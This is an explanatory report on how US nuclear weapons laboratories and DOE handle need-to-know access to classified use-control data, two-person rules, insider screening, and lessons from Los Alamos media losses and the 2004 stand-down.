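In 2010, DOE protected Sigma 14 data mostly by physical means. Servers and workstations on an accredited network had to be in alarmed vault-type rooms or approved alarmed containers, and only people with Sigma 14 authorization could access them. DOE did not approve Sigma 14 data for the main networks linking its weapons sites. It allowed Secret Sigma 15 files on two of those networks, the Enterprise Secure Network and SecureNet, if the sender encrypted them with Entrust or an approved equivalent. The 2026 order instead requires protection equivalent to the protection given to documents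 and hardware, and leaves the method to site plans.

At Sandia National Laboratories, most classified computing takes place on the Sandia Classified Network, which can hold information up to Secret Restricted Data. Staff use "metagroups" to let only specific people open a file. The course that describes metagroups doesn't explain who approves new members or how often anyone removes old ones. A Sandia sponsor must reconsider an outside user's need for specific information at least once a year.

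Livermore publishes more about its procedures. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Account Setup*, an employee needs a Q clearance to request an account on its classified supercomputers. The employee first asks for authorization under a plan for their part of the organization and then requests the account. Livermore manages the authorizations annually, so it regularly reviews its computer accounts even though DOE no longer requires a regular review for Sigma access.

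Livermore also monitors file permissions. Each folder has separate settings for its owner, a group of users and everyone else on the system. If a scientist accidentally opens a project folder to everyone, the computing center restricts access to the owner and group. This policy covers both classified and unclassified systems, and exceptions require written approval (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020). Home directories are open only to their owners.

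This is a strong protection against carelessness, because a forgotten setting does not leave a folder open for years. But it does not check whether everyone in the group needs every file. If 40 people belong to a group whose folder contains 500 reports, each of them can open all 500. On a network, the specific need-to-know test can easily become a decision about who belongs to a group, made once and seldom reconsidered.

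Los Alamos does not appear to publish a comparable account. Sinkula explains that staff there get Sigma 14, 15 and 20 access through a site control coordinator, but this process covers admission to the category, not access to files. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites* says that most information about high-performance computing at Los Alamos and Sandia is available only to people who can log in there. For all three laboratories, the public material does not show how the networks identify Sigma 15 files or how often they block an authorized user from opening one.

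### A Livermore engineer asks for a Sandia report

Suppose a Livermore engineer is changing a part in a warhead and has to make sure that it will not interfere with a use control device. The answer is in a Secret Sigma 15 report at Sandia's main site in New Mexico. The engineer has a Q clearance but has never worked on use control. The 2026 orders and the laboratories' public instructions imply roughly these checks:

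| Question | Who checks | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Does the engineer have a suitable clearance? | The sender at Sandia | None here, but getting a new Q clearance can take a long time |
| Do the engineer's duties require Sigma 15 information? | Livermore's site coordinator | The coordinator is away, or the engineer has not finished the training |
| Does the engineer need this report? | The report's author, project lead or other point of contact at Sandia | The author has retired, or nobody at Sandia knows the engineer's project |
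| Is the Sigma 15 authorization active? | The sender, probably with help from the site coordinators | The other site is slow to reply |
| Are the report's markings correct? | A classification reviewer at Sandia | The report is old, and few reviewers know the subject |
| May Livermore receive and store it? | The sender, with help from a Sandia administrator | Livermore's entry in the directory of approved sites is missing or out of date |
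| Can the report travel by network? | Sender and computer security staff, under the sites' security plans | The engineer has no classified account |
| Is there a suitable place to keep a paper copy? | The engineer and the people who manage the safe | Someone who knows the combination lacks Sigma 15 authorization |

The engineer first has to find out that the report exists, which may not be difficult. Sinkula notes that titles of classified documents must normally be unclassified so that people can use them in mail logs and databases. The engineer can therefore probably ask for the report by name.

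The classification review could cause a longer delay if it shows that one chapter describes a way to defeat the device. That is Sigma 14 information, which a Sigma 15 authorization does not cover. The engineer would have to ask Livermore's coordinator for a second authorization, or Sandia could remove the chapter and send a redacted copy. Redaction is better if the chapter has nothing to do with the new part, though someone at Sandia has to find time to do it.

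Sandia National Laboratories prefers to send classified information over an approved network. If an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory needs to use Sandia's classified network directly, Livermore's *Overview* directs staff to SARAPE, a web form for requesting accounts at other laboratories. According to Sandia's *SARAPE Annual Processing Agent Roles and Responsibilities Agreement*, an agent at Livermore verifies details such as the engineer's name and citizenship. An agent at Sandia then checks the justification for the account and returns the request to Livermore for correction if the justification is inadequate.

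Neither agent's listed duties include checking Sigma authorization or whether the engineer needs a particular report. An older form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *SecureNet Classified Guest Account Request Form*, asked applicants for their Sigma levels but told them to put "don't know" if they were unsure. An account should therefore count only as a way onto the network, and the report's owner must still decide whether to give the engineer access to the file.

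Sending a paper copy is slower. Sandia must double-wrap it, send it by an approved method and get a signed receipt from Livermore. Carrying it by hand is a last resort, even from Sandia's California site, which is across the street from Livermore. If an employee flies with a classified item that cannot be X-rayed at the airport, arranging another kind of screening may take up to two weeks.

No published figures show how long the whole process takes. DOE's 2010 order required headquarters staff, DOE sites outside the weapons enterprise and other agencies to apply at least 15 working days before a visit, but it let site coordinators agree on their own procedures for requests between weapons laboratories. A request could take an afternoon if the coordinators know each other and the engineer already has an account, or several weeks if the report is old and its author has left.

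The engineer's next request should be easier, since the engineer already has the clearance and Sigma 15 authorization. But someone at Sandia must still confirm the authorization and decide whether the engineer needs that report too. If the first authorization took ten working days and each report took half a day, an engineer who requested 30 reports in a year would wait ten days for the authorization and 15 days for the reports, but could do other work during much of that time.

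Sandia could avoid most of the 15 days by putting all 30 reports in one folder and approving the engineer's access to it once. But the engineer could then open every report, including any that turned out to be irrelevant to the new part.

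## Two-person rules at the laboratories and tests of whether a second person helps

Department of Energy Order 452.7A requires only one person with the right authorization and need to know to attend Sigma 14 or Sigma 15 matter, or keep it under control, when it is outside an approved safe or vault. A Livermore engineer who has received a Sandia report on a use control device may therefore read it alone, and the same rule applies to a paper on how to defeat the controls on a US weapon.

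Rules for access to the weapon itself are stricter. When a warhead's conventional explosive is exposed, DOE does not let anyone be alone within about six feet of it. Two-person rules at US nuclear sites generally apply to weapons, weapon material and cryptographic keys, and much less to reading data.

| Activity | Does DOE require two people? |
|---|---|
| Reading a Sigma 14 report | No |
| Working on a warhead with exposed conventional explosive | Yes, both within about six feet |
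| Handling 2 kilograms of plutonium metal | Yes, or equivalent surveillance, until August 2026; now up to each site's plan |
| Handling 300 grams of plutonium metal | No, one person may attend it |
| Copying classified files as a system administrator | Not in the orders on use control data or general security |

DOE does not explain why it treats data differently. This is probably partly because anyone watching a colleague read a secret report would need access to the report too, so a two-person rule would double the number of people exposed to it. The watcher also could not stop the reader from remembering the report, but could much more easily notice someone carrying a part out of the room.

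### Two people at a nuclear explosive

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), or Order 452.2G, which replaced a version from July 2020. It covers assembling, testing, moving and taking apart nuclear explosives. Much of this work happens at the Pantex plant in Texas, but the laboratories that design the weapons must review and agree to the original written procedures.

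DOE's "two-person concept" requires a team of at least two in the work area whenever a nuclear explosive is not protected by a dual-lock system or another security system that NNSA's safety reviewers have evaluated. Each member must have authorized access to the area, hold a certification of personal reliability, understand the task, and know the relevant safety and security rules. Each must also be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorized act and respond to it.

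For most work, DOE accepts "zone coverage", which means that a team meeting these requirements is in the area. It requires the stricter "person-to-person coverage" when a mistake or a deliberate act would be especially dangerous, such as when a warhead's conventional high explosive is exposed or when a warhead is connected to test equipment that could send current into its circuits. Warheads with insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident, need person-to-person coverage mainly when someone could reach the detonator cables.

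When workers assemble a warhead with conventional explosive, person-to-person coverage begins as soon as they open the explosive's container. Someone reads a step of the procedure aloud, and the team carries it out and documents that it is complete. One of the two workers may read only if both can move away from the warhead during the reading. Otherwise a third person must read. Both workers watch every operation, and each is responsible for checking that it is authorized and done correctly.

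Two-person coverage continues until the warhead can detonate only after it receives a special signal or is exposed to conditions specified in its design. Workers taking a warhead apart follow the same rule in reverse. During a pause they may step back, but they must be able to see anyone who approaches the warhead and must return to it if someone does.

DOE allows physical barriers to replace some of this supervision. If a cover prevents a lone person from getting immediate access to the dangerous parts, zone coverage is enough. Safety reviewers can also approve other methods. The order does not apply to emergency response teams or to certain Nevada experiments whose design prevents a nuclear chain reaction from sustaining itself.

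The two-person concept is meant to catch both accidents and sabotage, but the Department of Energy (DOE) does not rely on it alone to stop sabotage. DOE's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also requires periodic reviews of how someone might deliberately misuse or disable a weapon. At sites that work on nuclear explosives, these reviews must cover the work itself and the test equipment, tools and buildings. Two technicians could follow a procedure perfectly and still damage a weapon if someone had tampered with their tester beforehand.

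### Plutonium, enriched uranium and keys

The Department of Energy (DOE) divides special nuclear material into four categories by how much there is and how easily someone could make a bomb with it. For plutonium metal, Category I starts at 2 kilograms and Category II at 400 grams. DOE's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (Order 474.2A, 2023) required "two-person rules or equivalent surveillance" for both categories whenever the material was outside secured storage, and when staff opened or closed a storage area. For smaller amounts, at least one person had to attend the material when it was outside locked storage.

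A thief could try to get around these thresholds by collecting small amounts from several places. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1194-2011* (2011), a technical standard for controlling nuclear material, gives an example of three areas that each hold a Category III amount. Each contains 199 grams of pure plutonium. They also contain 1,800, 1,800 and 660 grams, respectively, in forms such as oxides, which count for a third of their weight because they take more work to turn into metal. The weighted total is 597 + 1,420 = 2,017 grams, just over the Category I threshold. The site must protect the three areas as Category I unless it can show that nobody could realistically collect all the material. This rule resembles Sigma 18's compilation rule but is easier to apply because plutonium can be weighed.

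Under the same standard, the two people must have a clear view of each other or of the material and be able to recognize a wrong procedure. They also need suitable training and must not have conflicting duties. A guard, for example, should not serve as the witness for a process worker, because the guard could see a container leave the room but might not know whether it was supposed to.

For routine surveillance, a site could use a machine in place of the second person. DOE accepted video detection and similar systems if the site had tested them extensively and if an alarm and a response would come before anyone reached the material. DOE has since archived this edition of the standard, and a newer one dates from 2019.

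In August 2026, the Department of Energy replaced Order 474.2A with Order 470.7. It kept the four categories and still requires sites to watch the material, but left out any mention of a two-person rule. A site may keep the rule in its security plan, and must do so for as long as the old requirements remain in its contract. On the same day, DOE issued the order on nuclear explosives, with its six-foot limit and instructions for reading aloud. DOE seems to have been willing to let sites decide how to watch plutonium while still prescribing how they watch a partly assembled warhead.

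Government offices that handle Top Secret cryptographic keys use a similar practice called two-person integrity, under which nobody may handle a key alone. An office can also split a key mathematically. For a 256-bit key, one person gets a random 256-bit string, and the other gets the string that produces the key when the two are combined bit by bit. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key.

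A key is information, like a report and unlike a warhead, but its holders need to load it into a machine rather than study it. A two-person rule for keys therefore interrupts work only when someone loads, moves or replaces one, while the same rule for reports would interrupt work whenever someone read one.

### Records, components and computer administrators

The division between objects and data has some exceptions. Under the 2011 standard, a second authorized person had to verify and sign any change to an original record that could affect the nuclear material accounts. This two-party approval protects the data from falsification but does not restrict who may read it.

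Order 474.2A also required sites to record who witnessed the attachment or removal of a tamper-indicating seal, which is a narrow two-person rule. It separated duties by normally barring one custodian from being responsible for both areas when material moved between them, because that person could have hidden a loss in one area by falsifying the other's records.

Weapon parts are another exception. The rules for Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 cover hardware as well as documents, so a single authorized person may attend a use control component on a workbench. NNSA's field offices can add a two-person requirement for particular equipment, but Order 452.7A does not impose one. The damage someone could do in a few minutes alone probably matters most, and a use control component on a workbench is less dangerous than a warhead.

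Neither Order 452.7A nor Order 470.7 requires two people when an administrator copies classified files or when someone enters a vault that holds computer drives, though individual sites may require this in their security plans. An administrator can often copy thousands of files without reading any of them, so a second person could supervise the copying without learning what the files say. The argument against a two-person rule for reading is therefore much weaker when applied to copying.

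### The Human Reliability Program

A two-person rule works badly if one of the two is drunk, desperate for money or planning a theft. The federal government therefore screens people in the most dangerous jobs more closely than it screens other Q-cleared employees. The screening rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under the title *Human Reliability Program*.

The program covers people who work on nuclear explosives and people who have access to, transport or protect Category I amounts of nuclear material. It also covers anyone who can learn about weaknesses in how weapons or large amounts of material are protected during transport. People in this last group are covered because of what they know, but they may still read the information alone. Managers can nominate other positions that could seriously affect national security, subject to approval by a senior official. This provision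 could include computer administrators, although the regulation does not name them.

Before nominating a position for the extra screening, a manager must consider whether tighter controls would make the screening unnecessary. If a new lock or procedure would be enough, the site must use it where practicable. In Order 470.7, DOE also tells contractors to enroll the minimum number of people needed for effective operations.

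Members need a Q clearance and must be recertified every year. Their supervisor reviews their behavior, a doctor and a psychologist examine them, a manager considers the results, and a security specialist checks their file. The psychological exam consists of a yearly interview and a written test at the start and every third year. Warning signs include money problems, violence, deceit, and sudden changes in mood or behavior. Officials must decide against anyone whose eligibility is in any doubt.

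Each member also takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. Failing to appear within two hours of being notified counts as refusing the test. A member with a breath alcohol result of 0.02 percent, well below the usual legal limit for driving, must go home and stay away from these duties for 24 hours. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Anyone who used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.

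Members must report any condition that requires medication or treatment, and after five consecutive days of sick leave they must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties. They must also report signs that another member may be unreliable, so a technician whose partner becomes withdrawn and careless is supposed to tell someone before the partner makes a mistake.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that a member is unreliable must remove that person from the work immediately. Temporary removal is a precaution and does not by itself justify cutting the person's pay. This pay rule probably makes colleagues more willing to report a problem, but members may still hide their own illness or debt if they fear losing the job permanently.

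The Department of Energy (DOE) rule *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on 29 May, would have made the program's regulation expire after five years unless DOE extended it. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July because of adverse comments, but a companion proposal with the same goal is still pending.

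### Why two checkers are rarely twice as good

Even two sober, honest people can miss the same mistake. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100, both will miss the same error only 1 time in 10,000 provided they are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss the errors the first missed than any others.

In their Sandia handbook on human reliability, Swain and Guttmann gave formulas for five levels of dependence between people or tasks. In the table, N is the probability that a checker working alone misses an error, and the last two columns assume N is 0.01.

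| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Value | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Out of 10,000 errors, a single checker would miss 100. Adding a second checker would cut the misses to 1 if the two were independent, but only to about 50 if they were highly dependent.

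All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)N, with d equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. One interpretation is that the second checker repeats the first checker's mistake with probability d and otherwise checks independently. Adding the second checker reduces missed errors by a factor of 1/(d + (1 − d)N), which is at most 1/d.

Under high dependence, a second checker can never prevent more than half of the misses, however careful the two people become. If better training reduces N from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance that both people miss an error falls from about 0.005 to 0.0005, but the second person still catches only about half of the errors the first one misses. To get more from the second person, the organization has to make the two checks more independent.

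An analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies to a particular job, because the formulas don't show it. The judgment rests on circumstances such as whether the checkers had the same training, whether one is the other's boss, and whether both rely on the same document. Choosing high rather than low dependence multiplies the estimated number of missed errors by more than eight.

DOE's procedure for nuclear explosives probably reduces some kinds of dependence between the workers but leaves others. Reading each step aloud makes it harder for both workers to skip one, and making each responsible discourages either from leaving the checking to the other. But both hear the same instructions, so if the written procedure contains a mistake, they will probably both make it. This is a good reason for the laboratories to review the procedures beforehand.

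### How to test a second check

DOE Order 474.2A required each site to have a program for testing its protections for nuclear material, with clear criteria for passing and failing. Sites with Category I or II material also had to run a joint exercise of guards, physical security and material control at least once a year. Such an exercise could test whether a worker notices a colleague removing a container. The order contains no results, and workers who know an exercise is under way may watch more carefully than usual.

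Serious mistakes on nuclear explosives should be rare, so measuring the effect of a second person by counting mistakes would take a very long time. Hospitals and software teams make far more errors that researchers can count. Many hospitals have two nurses check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it to a patient, and many software companies have an engineer review a colleague's code before it becomes part of the product.

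Simply comparing error rates for drugs checked by one nurse and drugs checked by two could be badly misleading. On a hypothetical ward, single nurses give the ordinary drugs and get 2 percent of doses wrong, while pairs of nurses give the difficult drugs and get 3 percent wrong. A nurse working alone would get 6 percent of the difficult doses wrong, so the second nurse halves the errors, but the double-checked drugs still have the higher error rate. A fair test would randomly assign similar doses to one nurse or two.

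Researchers also need to watch how the nurses check. If one nurse calculates a dose and asks a colleague, "It's five milligrams, right?", the colleague already has an answer in mind. The checks are much more independent if the colleague calculates the dose before comparing results. Hospital records might count either method as a completed double-check, so researchers using only those records could not explain why the second nurse did or did not help.

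The error count should come from an observer or from a comparison with the prescription. Voluntary incident reports are a poor substitute because a second nurse may notice more mistakes, so reports could rise even as the hospital became safer.

A study should also measure the time that checking takes. In the imaginary ward, double-checking prevents 30 errors in every 1,000 difficult doses. If each check takes three minutes of the second nurse's time, that is 50 hours for 1,000 doses, or 100 minutes per error prevented. That time would be very well spent if the errors could kill someone, but poorly spent if most of them were doses given five minutes late.

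Code review is harder to measure because reviewers do more than look for faults. They may also ask for a clearer variable name or suggest a simpler design, so the number of comments is a bad measure of how many faults they catch. Researchers can instead plant known faults in the code and count how many the reviewers find. But they also have to include samples without planted faults, since reviewers who expect a fault in every sample will search harder than they normally do.

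These settings correspond to different nuclear controls. Two nurses preparing a drug together are fairly similar to two technicians assembling a warhead. Code review is closer to two-party approval, because the reviewer sees the proposed change but doesn't watch a colleague make it.

### Sagan's argument against adding people

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that redundancy can make nuclear facilities less secure. An extra guard may be a thief or a saboteur. People also tend to work less hard when they believe someone else will catch a problem. And an organization that feels safer may take more risks, which can cancel out the added safety.

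A two-person rule can require more staff, which raises the chance that one of them is a thief. Suppose 50 people at a site can work alone with valuable material, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief. The chance that the staff includes at least one thief is 4.9 percent. If the site introduces a two-person rule and hires another 50 people to keep up with the work, that chance rises to 9.5 percent.

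The rule can still be worthwhile if the partners pay attention. Suppose each thief makes one attempt and has an honest partner. If partners miss half of all attempts, the chance that a theft succeeds is 4.9 percent, the same as before the site doubled its staff. If they miss one attempt in ten, the chance falls to 1 percent. Sagan's objection is therefore much weaker when partners are attentive.

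A site can avoid adding insiders by pairing people who already have access, though it then gets less work done. DOE's instruction to keep the Human Reliability Program as small as possible fits this approach, and so does the program's screening, which should make each member less likely to steal.

Whether an extra person helps also depends on what that person can do. An additional guard with a gun and a set of keys can cause harm alone, while a second technician at a warhead is not supposed to be alone with it. Sagan's argument about insiders therefore applies more directly to the guard, but it also applies to the technician if people routinely ignore the two-person rule.

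Reduced effort is harder to prevent. DOE makes both workers responsible for the operation, but sharing responsibility may itself lead each to rely on the other. The requirement that both watch every step is more useful because a supervisor can see whether they are doing it. When the second person approves requests on a computer, a supervisor can see that they clicked "approve", but it is much harder to tell whether they read the request.

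Overconfidence in a check can cancel its benefit even when the checker does a decent job. If an engineer makes mistakes in 1 percent of changes and a reviewer catches half, mistakes get through in 0.5 percent of changes. If the engineer grows careless because a reviewer will look at the code, and makes mistakes in 2 percent of changes, then 1 percent get through, the same as with a careful engineer and no reviewer. A study that counted only the reviewer's catches would find twice as many, and the review would look more successful.

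### Theft and collusion

Tests with honest mistakes cannot show how well a second person would stop a thief. Unlike a nurse who misreads a label, a thief can choose the moment when a colleague is least attentive. The thief may also know which partner never asks questions and have an innocent explanation ready. A partner who catches 99 percent of honest mistakes could easily catch a much smaller share of thefts.

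Tests of honest errors can also understate how much a second person helps against theft. Putting a piece of plutonium in a bag looks very different from normal work, whereas a slightly wrong measurement may look fine. The risk of being caught may also deter a thief, but it cannot deter mistakes that people don't know they are making. If a partner would catch half of all thefts, many tempted employees would probably not try, and a test of honest errors would not measure this benefit.

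A partner who notices a theft also has to stop it or report it, which may damage a friendship or make work unpleasant. Most people would readily point out a wrong dose to a colleague but would find it much harder to accuse the same colleague of stealing, particularly when there might be an innocent explanation. An exercise in which an actor plays the thief would miss much of this difficulty, because the worker and the actor have no history together.

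The two-person rule fails if both members of the team collude. If 1 employee in 1,000 is a thief, two employees chosen at random will both be thieves only about once in a million pairs. Collusion can be more likely than that because one employee may recruit the other, or they may already be friends who share a grievance. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her together.

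Changing partners at random makes collusion harder but does not rule it out. In a group of 100 people with two conspirators, a random schedule would pair them on about 1 shift in 99. Over 250 working days, they could expect to work together two or three times, and one shift might be enough. If they can trade shifts with colleagues, they can arrange to work together without waiting for the schedule to pair them.

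In computer work, the second person may also not understand what they see. A technician can tell when a colleague picks up the wrong part, but an engineer watching an administrator run a long backup script may not realize that one line sends a copy to another machine. DOE's requirement that both people understand the task is therefore at least as important for copying files as for assembling a warhead, and it greatly limits who can serve as the second person.

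## What inspections and lost-media incidents showed

Outside reviewers have checked whether laboratory staff follow the rules for classified information, most publicly at Los Alamos between 1999 and 2009. They repeatedly found people with more access than their jobs required. They also found that a ten-month stoppage there had begun partly because of two supposedly missing computer disks that had never existed.

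### A 1999 review of old warnings

In March 1999, amid allegations that China had stolen US warhead secrets, President Clinton asked for an inquiry into security at the weapons laboratories. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) gave the job to a four-member panel led by Warren Rudman, a former senator. In 90 days, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

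The panel concluded that DOE had the worst record on secrecy that panel members had ever encountered. The panel relied mainly on interviews and on reports that GAO, DOE's inspector general and others had written over more than 25 years. These sources are strong evidence that the problems lasted a long time, but they do not provide a failure rate, such as the share of employees who could open files they did not need.

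In 1990 and 1991, DOE's inspector general reported that one weapons laboratory had obtained Q clearances for more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. DOE had cleared some people for secure areas only to shorten their walk from car to office. Once employees had unneeded clearances, the need-to-know rule was the only barrier between them and the classified files.

In 1986, DOE inspectors warned that any authorized user of one weapons laboratory's computer system could declassify a file without detection and move it from the secure part to the open part. In April 1999, the energy secretary confirmed that someone had moved classified weapons codes at Los Alamos to an unclassified system.

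The panel was more positive about fences, guards and alarms. It found hard evidence of only sporadic penetration by foreign intelligence services, but warned that the laboratories could easily have missed a major theft. It called the actual damage unknown and perhaps unknowable. Congress responded by creating NNSA, which began work in March 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

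### Two disks that never existed

The laboratories kept much of their classified data on removable media, such as CDs, Zip disks and hard drives that slide out of a computer. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) lists several losses. In 2000, two hard drives with weapon design information, which belonged to DOE's Nuclear Emergency Search Team, went missing for a time. Recovering a drive does not prove that nobody copied its contents while it was missing.

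In late 2003, after more reports of missing items, Los Alamos counted its removable media and found over 80,000 pieces. Staff moved data to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which cut the total to about 35,000. In July 2004, a spokesman put the number at 30,000 to 40,000, according to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown*. The spokesman said that in two recent cases the laboratory had planned to destroy the missing items and had concluded that the paperwork was incomplete.

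On 7 July 2004, employees reported two more disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day. On 23 July, the deputy energy secretary ordered every DOE site with individually tracked classified media to stop using the media until it had counted and secured them.

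DOE set conditions for restarting. According to InformationWeek's *Energy Department Bans Some Removable Storage*, each site had to count every item of media and recount weekly. Trained custodians would keep the media in approved storage and record who borrowed each item. An independent team had to verify the arrangements, and the deputy secretary had to approve each restart personally.

Investigators concluded that the two disks had never been created. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that the laboratory's records contained inventory numbers for them anyway, and that employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. Nanos said that someone had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory fired two employees and acknowledged that it might have solved the mystery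 quickly if they had not falsified the sheet.

An honest count would have revealed two entries with no disks, and a manager could have asked about them while people still remembered what had happened. The rule requiring a count was sound, but a signature was not proof that anyone had counted. Involving a second person did not help either, because both people took part in the deception.

### What the stoppage cost

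The Los Alamos stoppage officially lasted from 16 July 2004 to 27 May 2005, but most work resumed much sooner. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 341 of them low-risk, and all 341 had permission to resume by 18 August. Work with classified removable media was in the highest-risk group, and the last media library did not get permission to reopen until 27 January 2005.

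| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $121 million | Labor and other direct costs of stopped activities |
| Los Alamos, adjusted by GAO | About $155 million | The same, plus support for activities still stopped |
| NNSA | $370 million | An upper limit, which includes much work that had already resumed |
| Other DOE sites | $13.2 million | The halt in use of removable media only |

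The first and third estimates differ mainly because Los Alamos and NNSA treated partly reopened units differently. GAO gives the example of a unit with labor costs of $10,000 a day that spends 10 percent of its time on high-risk work. Once only that work was still stopped, Los Alamos would count $1,000 a day as a cost of the stoppage, while NNSA would count the full $10,000.

GAO could not calculate the true cost because Los Alamos had not recorded how employees spent their time. When NNSA asked the laboratory to reconstruct the hours from October 2004 onward, it replied that this would take over 16,000 hours of work and cost $1.6 million.

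Los Alamos cost more than $1.5 billion a year to run, so the estimates of $121 million and $370 million are at most about 8 and 25 percent of a year's operating costs. That is a large loss, but it happened once and would have been far more harmful if it had recurred every year.

The stoppage delayed research as well. The refurbishment of the W76, a Navy warhead, entered production three months late. An experiment on nuclear material for another warhead was delayed by at least six months. Los Alamos also canceled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without it.

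Program managers told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005. The programs did this partly by leaving less time to analyze test results and correct designs. That could have caused problems if a test had gone badly, but the results up to then had matched predictions.

Only part of this cost came from media security, since the laboratory was also dealing with the laser accident and other safety problems. The $13.2 million at other sites is a better guide to the cost of getting removable media under control. Livermore reported $4.7 million and Sandia $2.6 million, mostly for counting items, entering them in tracking systems, destroying unused media and training staff. The sites used different accounting methods, and several reported no cost at all, so the true total was probably higher. Almost all DOE sites resumed work within six weeks.

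The government paid for nearly all of the Los Alamos stoppage. In written remarks for the March 2005 hearing *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities*, the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce blamed the University of California for mismanagement and argued that it should pay at least some of the cost. The next month, NNSA proposed to refuse only $14.3 million of the university's costs for running the laboratory during the stoppage. DOE later opened the contract to competition, and a consortium that included the university won it.

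### Barcodes and central libraries

Los Alamos had begun planning a better tracking system before the disks were reported missing. At the time, more than 45 groups used one tracking program, while others had built their own. *Sixty Percent Conceptual Design Report* (Gardiner, Graton and colleagues, 2003) proposed a single database that would show where each item was and who was responsible for it.

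They planned to introduce the system in three phases. Staff would first use barcode readers to count items and update the database. The laboratory would then attach radio tags to the media and install gates at vault exits to detect them. Finally, the gates would read a chip in each employee's badge and check whether the item was signed out.

Barcodes would have made it harder to fake a count, because employees would have had to scan each item instead of just signing a sheet. They would not have prevented someone from entering a number for a disk that nobody had made.

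During the stoppage, Los Alamos moved its media into 20 central libraries run by security specialists. It destroyed about 15,000 more pieces, which left 20,000. The specialists counted them daily until NNSA allowed weekly counts in February 2005. The scientists who used a disk no longer did the official count, and this separation of duties gave them less opportunity to hide a mistake.

By 2008, according to GAO, the number of pieces of media had fallen to just over 4,300, about 95 percent fewer than in 2003. A smaller collection is much easier to count, but counting can't show whether someone has copied a disk.

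### The flash drive of 2006

On 17 October 2006, police answering a call at a home in Los Alamos found a flash drive with images of classified documents and several hundred printed pages with classified markings. The resident had worked for a laboratory subcontractor, scanning old weapons documents in a vault-type room (a secure room for storing and using classified material). DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, investigated how the material had left the laboratory and reported his findings in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. His staff interviewed more than 80 people, examined the room and ran limited tests of the computer controls.

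After the 1999 case, the energy secretary ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified information to unclassified systems and devices. Seven years later, none of the ports that could be used for copying had been disabled or locked on the classified computers in this room. Los Alamos managers found open ports in many of the laboratory's more than 2,700 other classified work areas.

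The worker also had permission to use a high-speed classified printer, even though the job consisted of scanning and indexing. The laboratory gave all users printer access regardless of their duties. Colleagues said they could not have heard the printer over the noise in the room, and nobody was assigned to watch what it printed, so having other people nearby provided little protection.

Friedman concluded that the worker's own violations appeared to be the root cause, but also blamed the laboratory for lacking some policies and failing to enforce the ones it had. A locked port would have made the violation much harder.

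In 2004, the inventory system raised an alarm about disks that did not exist. In 2006, it did not detect that copies of real documents had left the building, because the flash drive was not on any list and the originals were still in the vault. The laboratory learned of the loss only through an unrelated police call.

### Computers that cannot write to portable media

A more direct way to prevent copying is to remove drives and open ports from the computers people use. In "diskless" computing, classified files stay on a central server. Scientists work on them through a screen, keyboard and mouse and cannot save them to a portable device. Gardiner and colleagues had suggested such a system in 2003, well before the flash drive was taken out of the building.

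After the 2006 case, NNSA ordered a full switch to diskless classified computing. Los Alamos National Laboratory later reported that it had met its targets for reducing the number of classified computers that could write to portable media and was on track to finish by the end of that fiscal year. It had also opened a "Super Vault-Type Room" for classified material, modeled on bank facilities.

The laboratory was describing its own progress, and the public reviews that followed do not show whether the conversion worked. GAO's 2008 review confirmed that the laboratory was consolidating its media in fewer places, but it did not cover computer security, so it did not test whether employees could still copy files. DOE's own inspectors visited Los Alamos in 2008, but *Safeguards and Security Evaluations Reports*, the department's list of their work, marks the resulting report as classified.

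GAO also found that the improvements had not reached every kind of classified material. Los Alamos kept some of its roughly 60,000 classified weapon parts in unapproved containers. The inspector general had found in 2007 that the lab did not track all of these parts or count them regularly. A thief might learn a lot from a part's shape, so better control of disks was not enough.

### Need to know on the Los Alamos network

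Moving files from disks to a network made the network's access controls more important. GAO tested those controls between November 2008 and July 2009 for *Information Security* (2009). The network had over 3,900 computers and other devices and about 3,800 users. It could hold Secret Restricted Data in many of the Sigma categories, including Sigma 15 but not Sigma 14. GAO examined five connected systems that were critical to the laboratory's weapons work.

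GAO found that users at Los Alamos had more access than their jobs required. The laboratory recorded successful and failed logins but not some other important events. It tested its own security every year, but GAO's tests found numerous weaknesses that the laboratory's tests had missed. The public report does not give the number of users with too much access, because GAO put its specific examples in a classified version.

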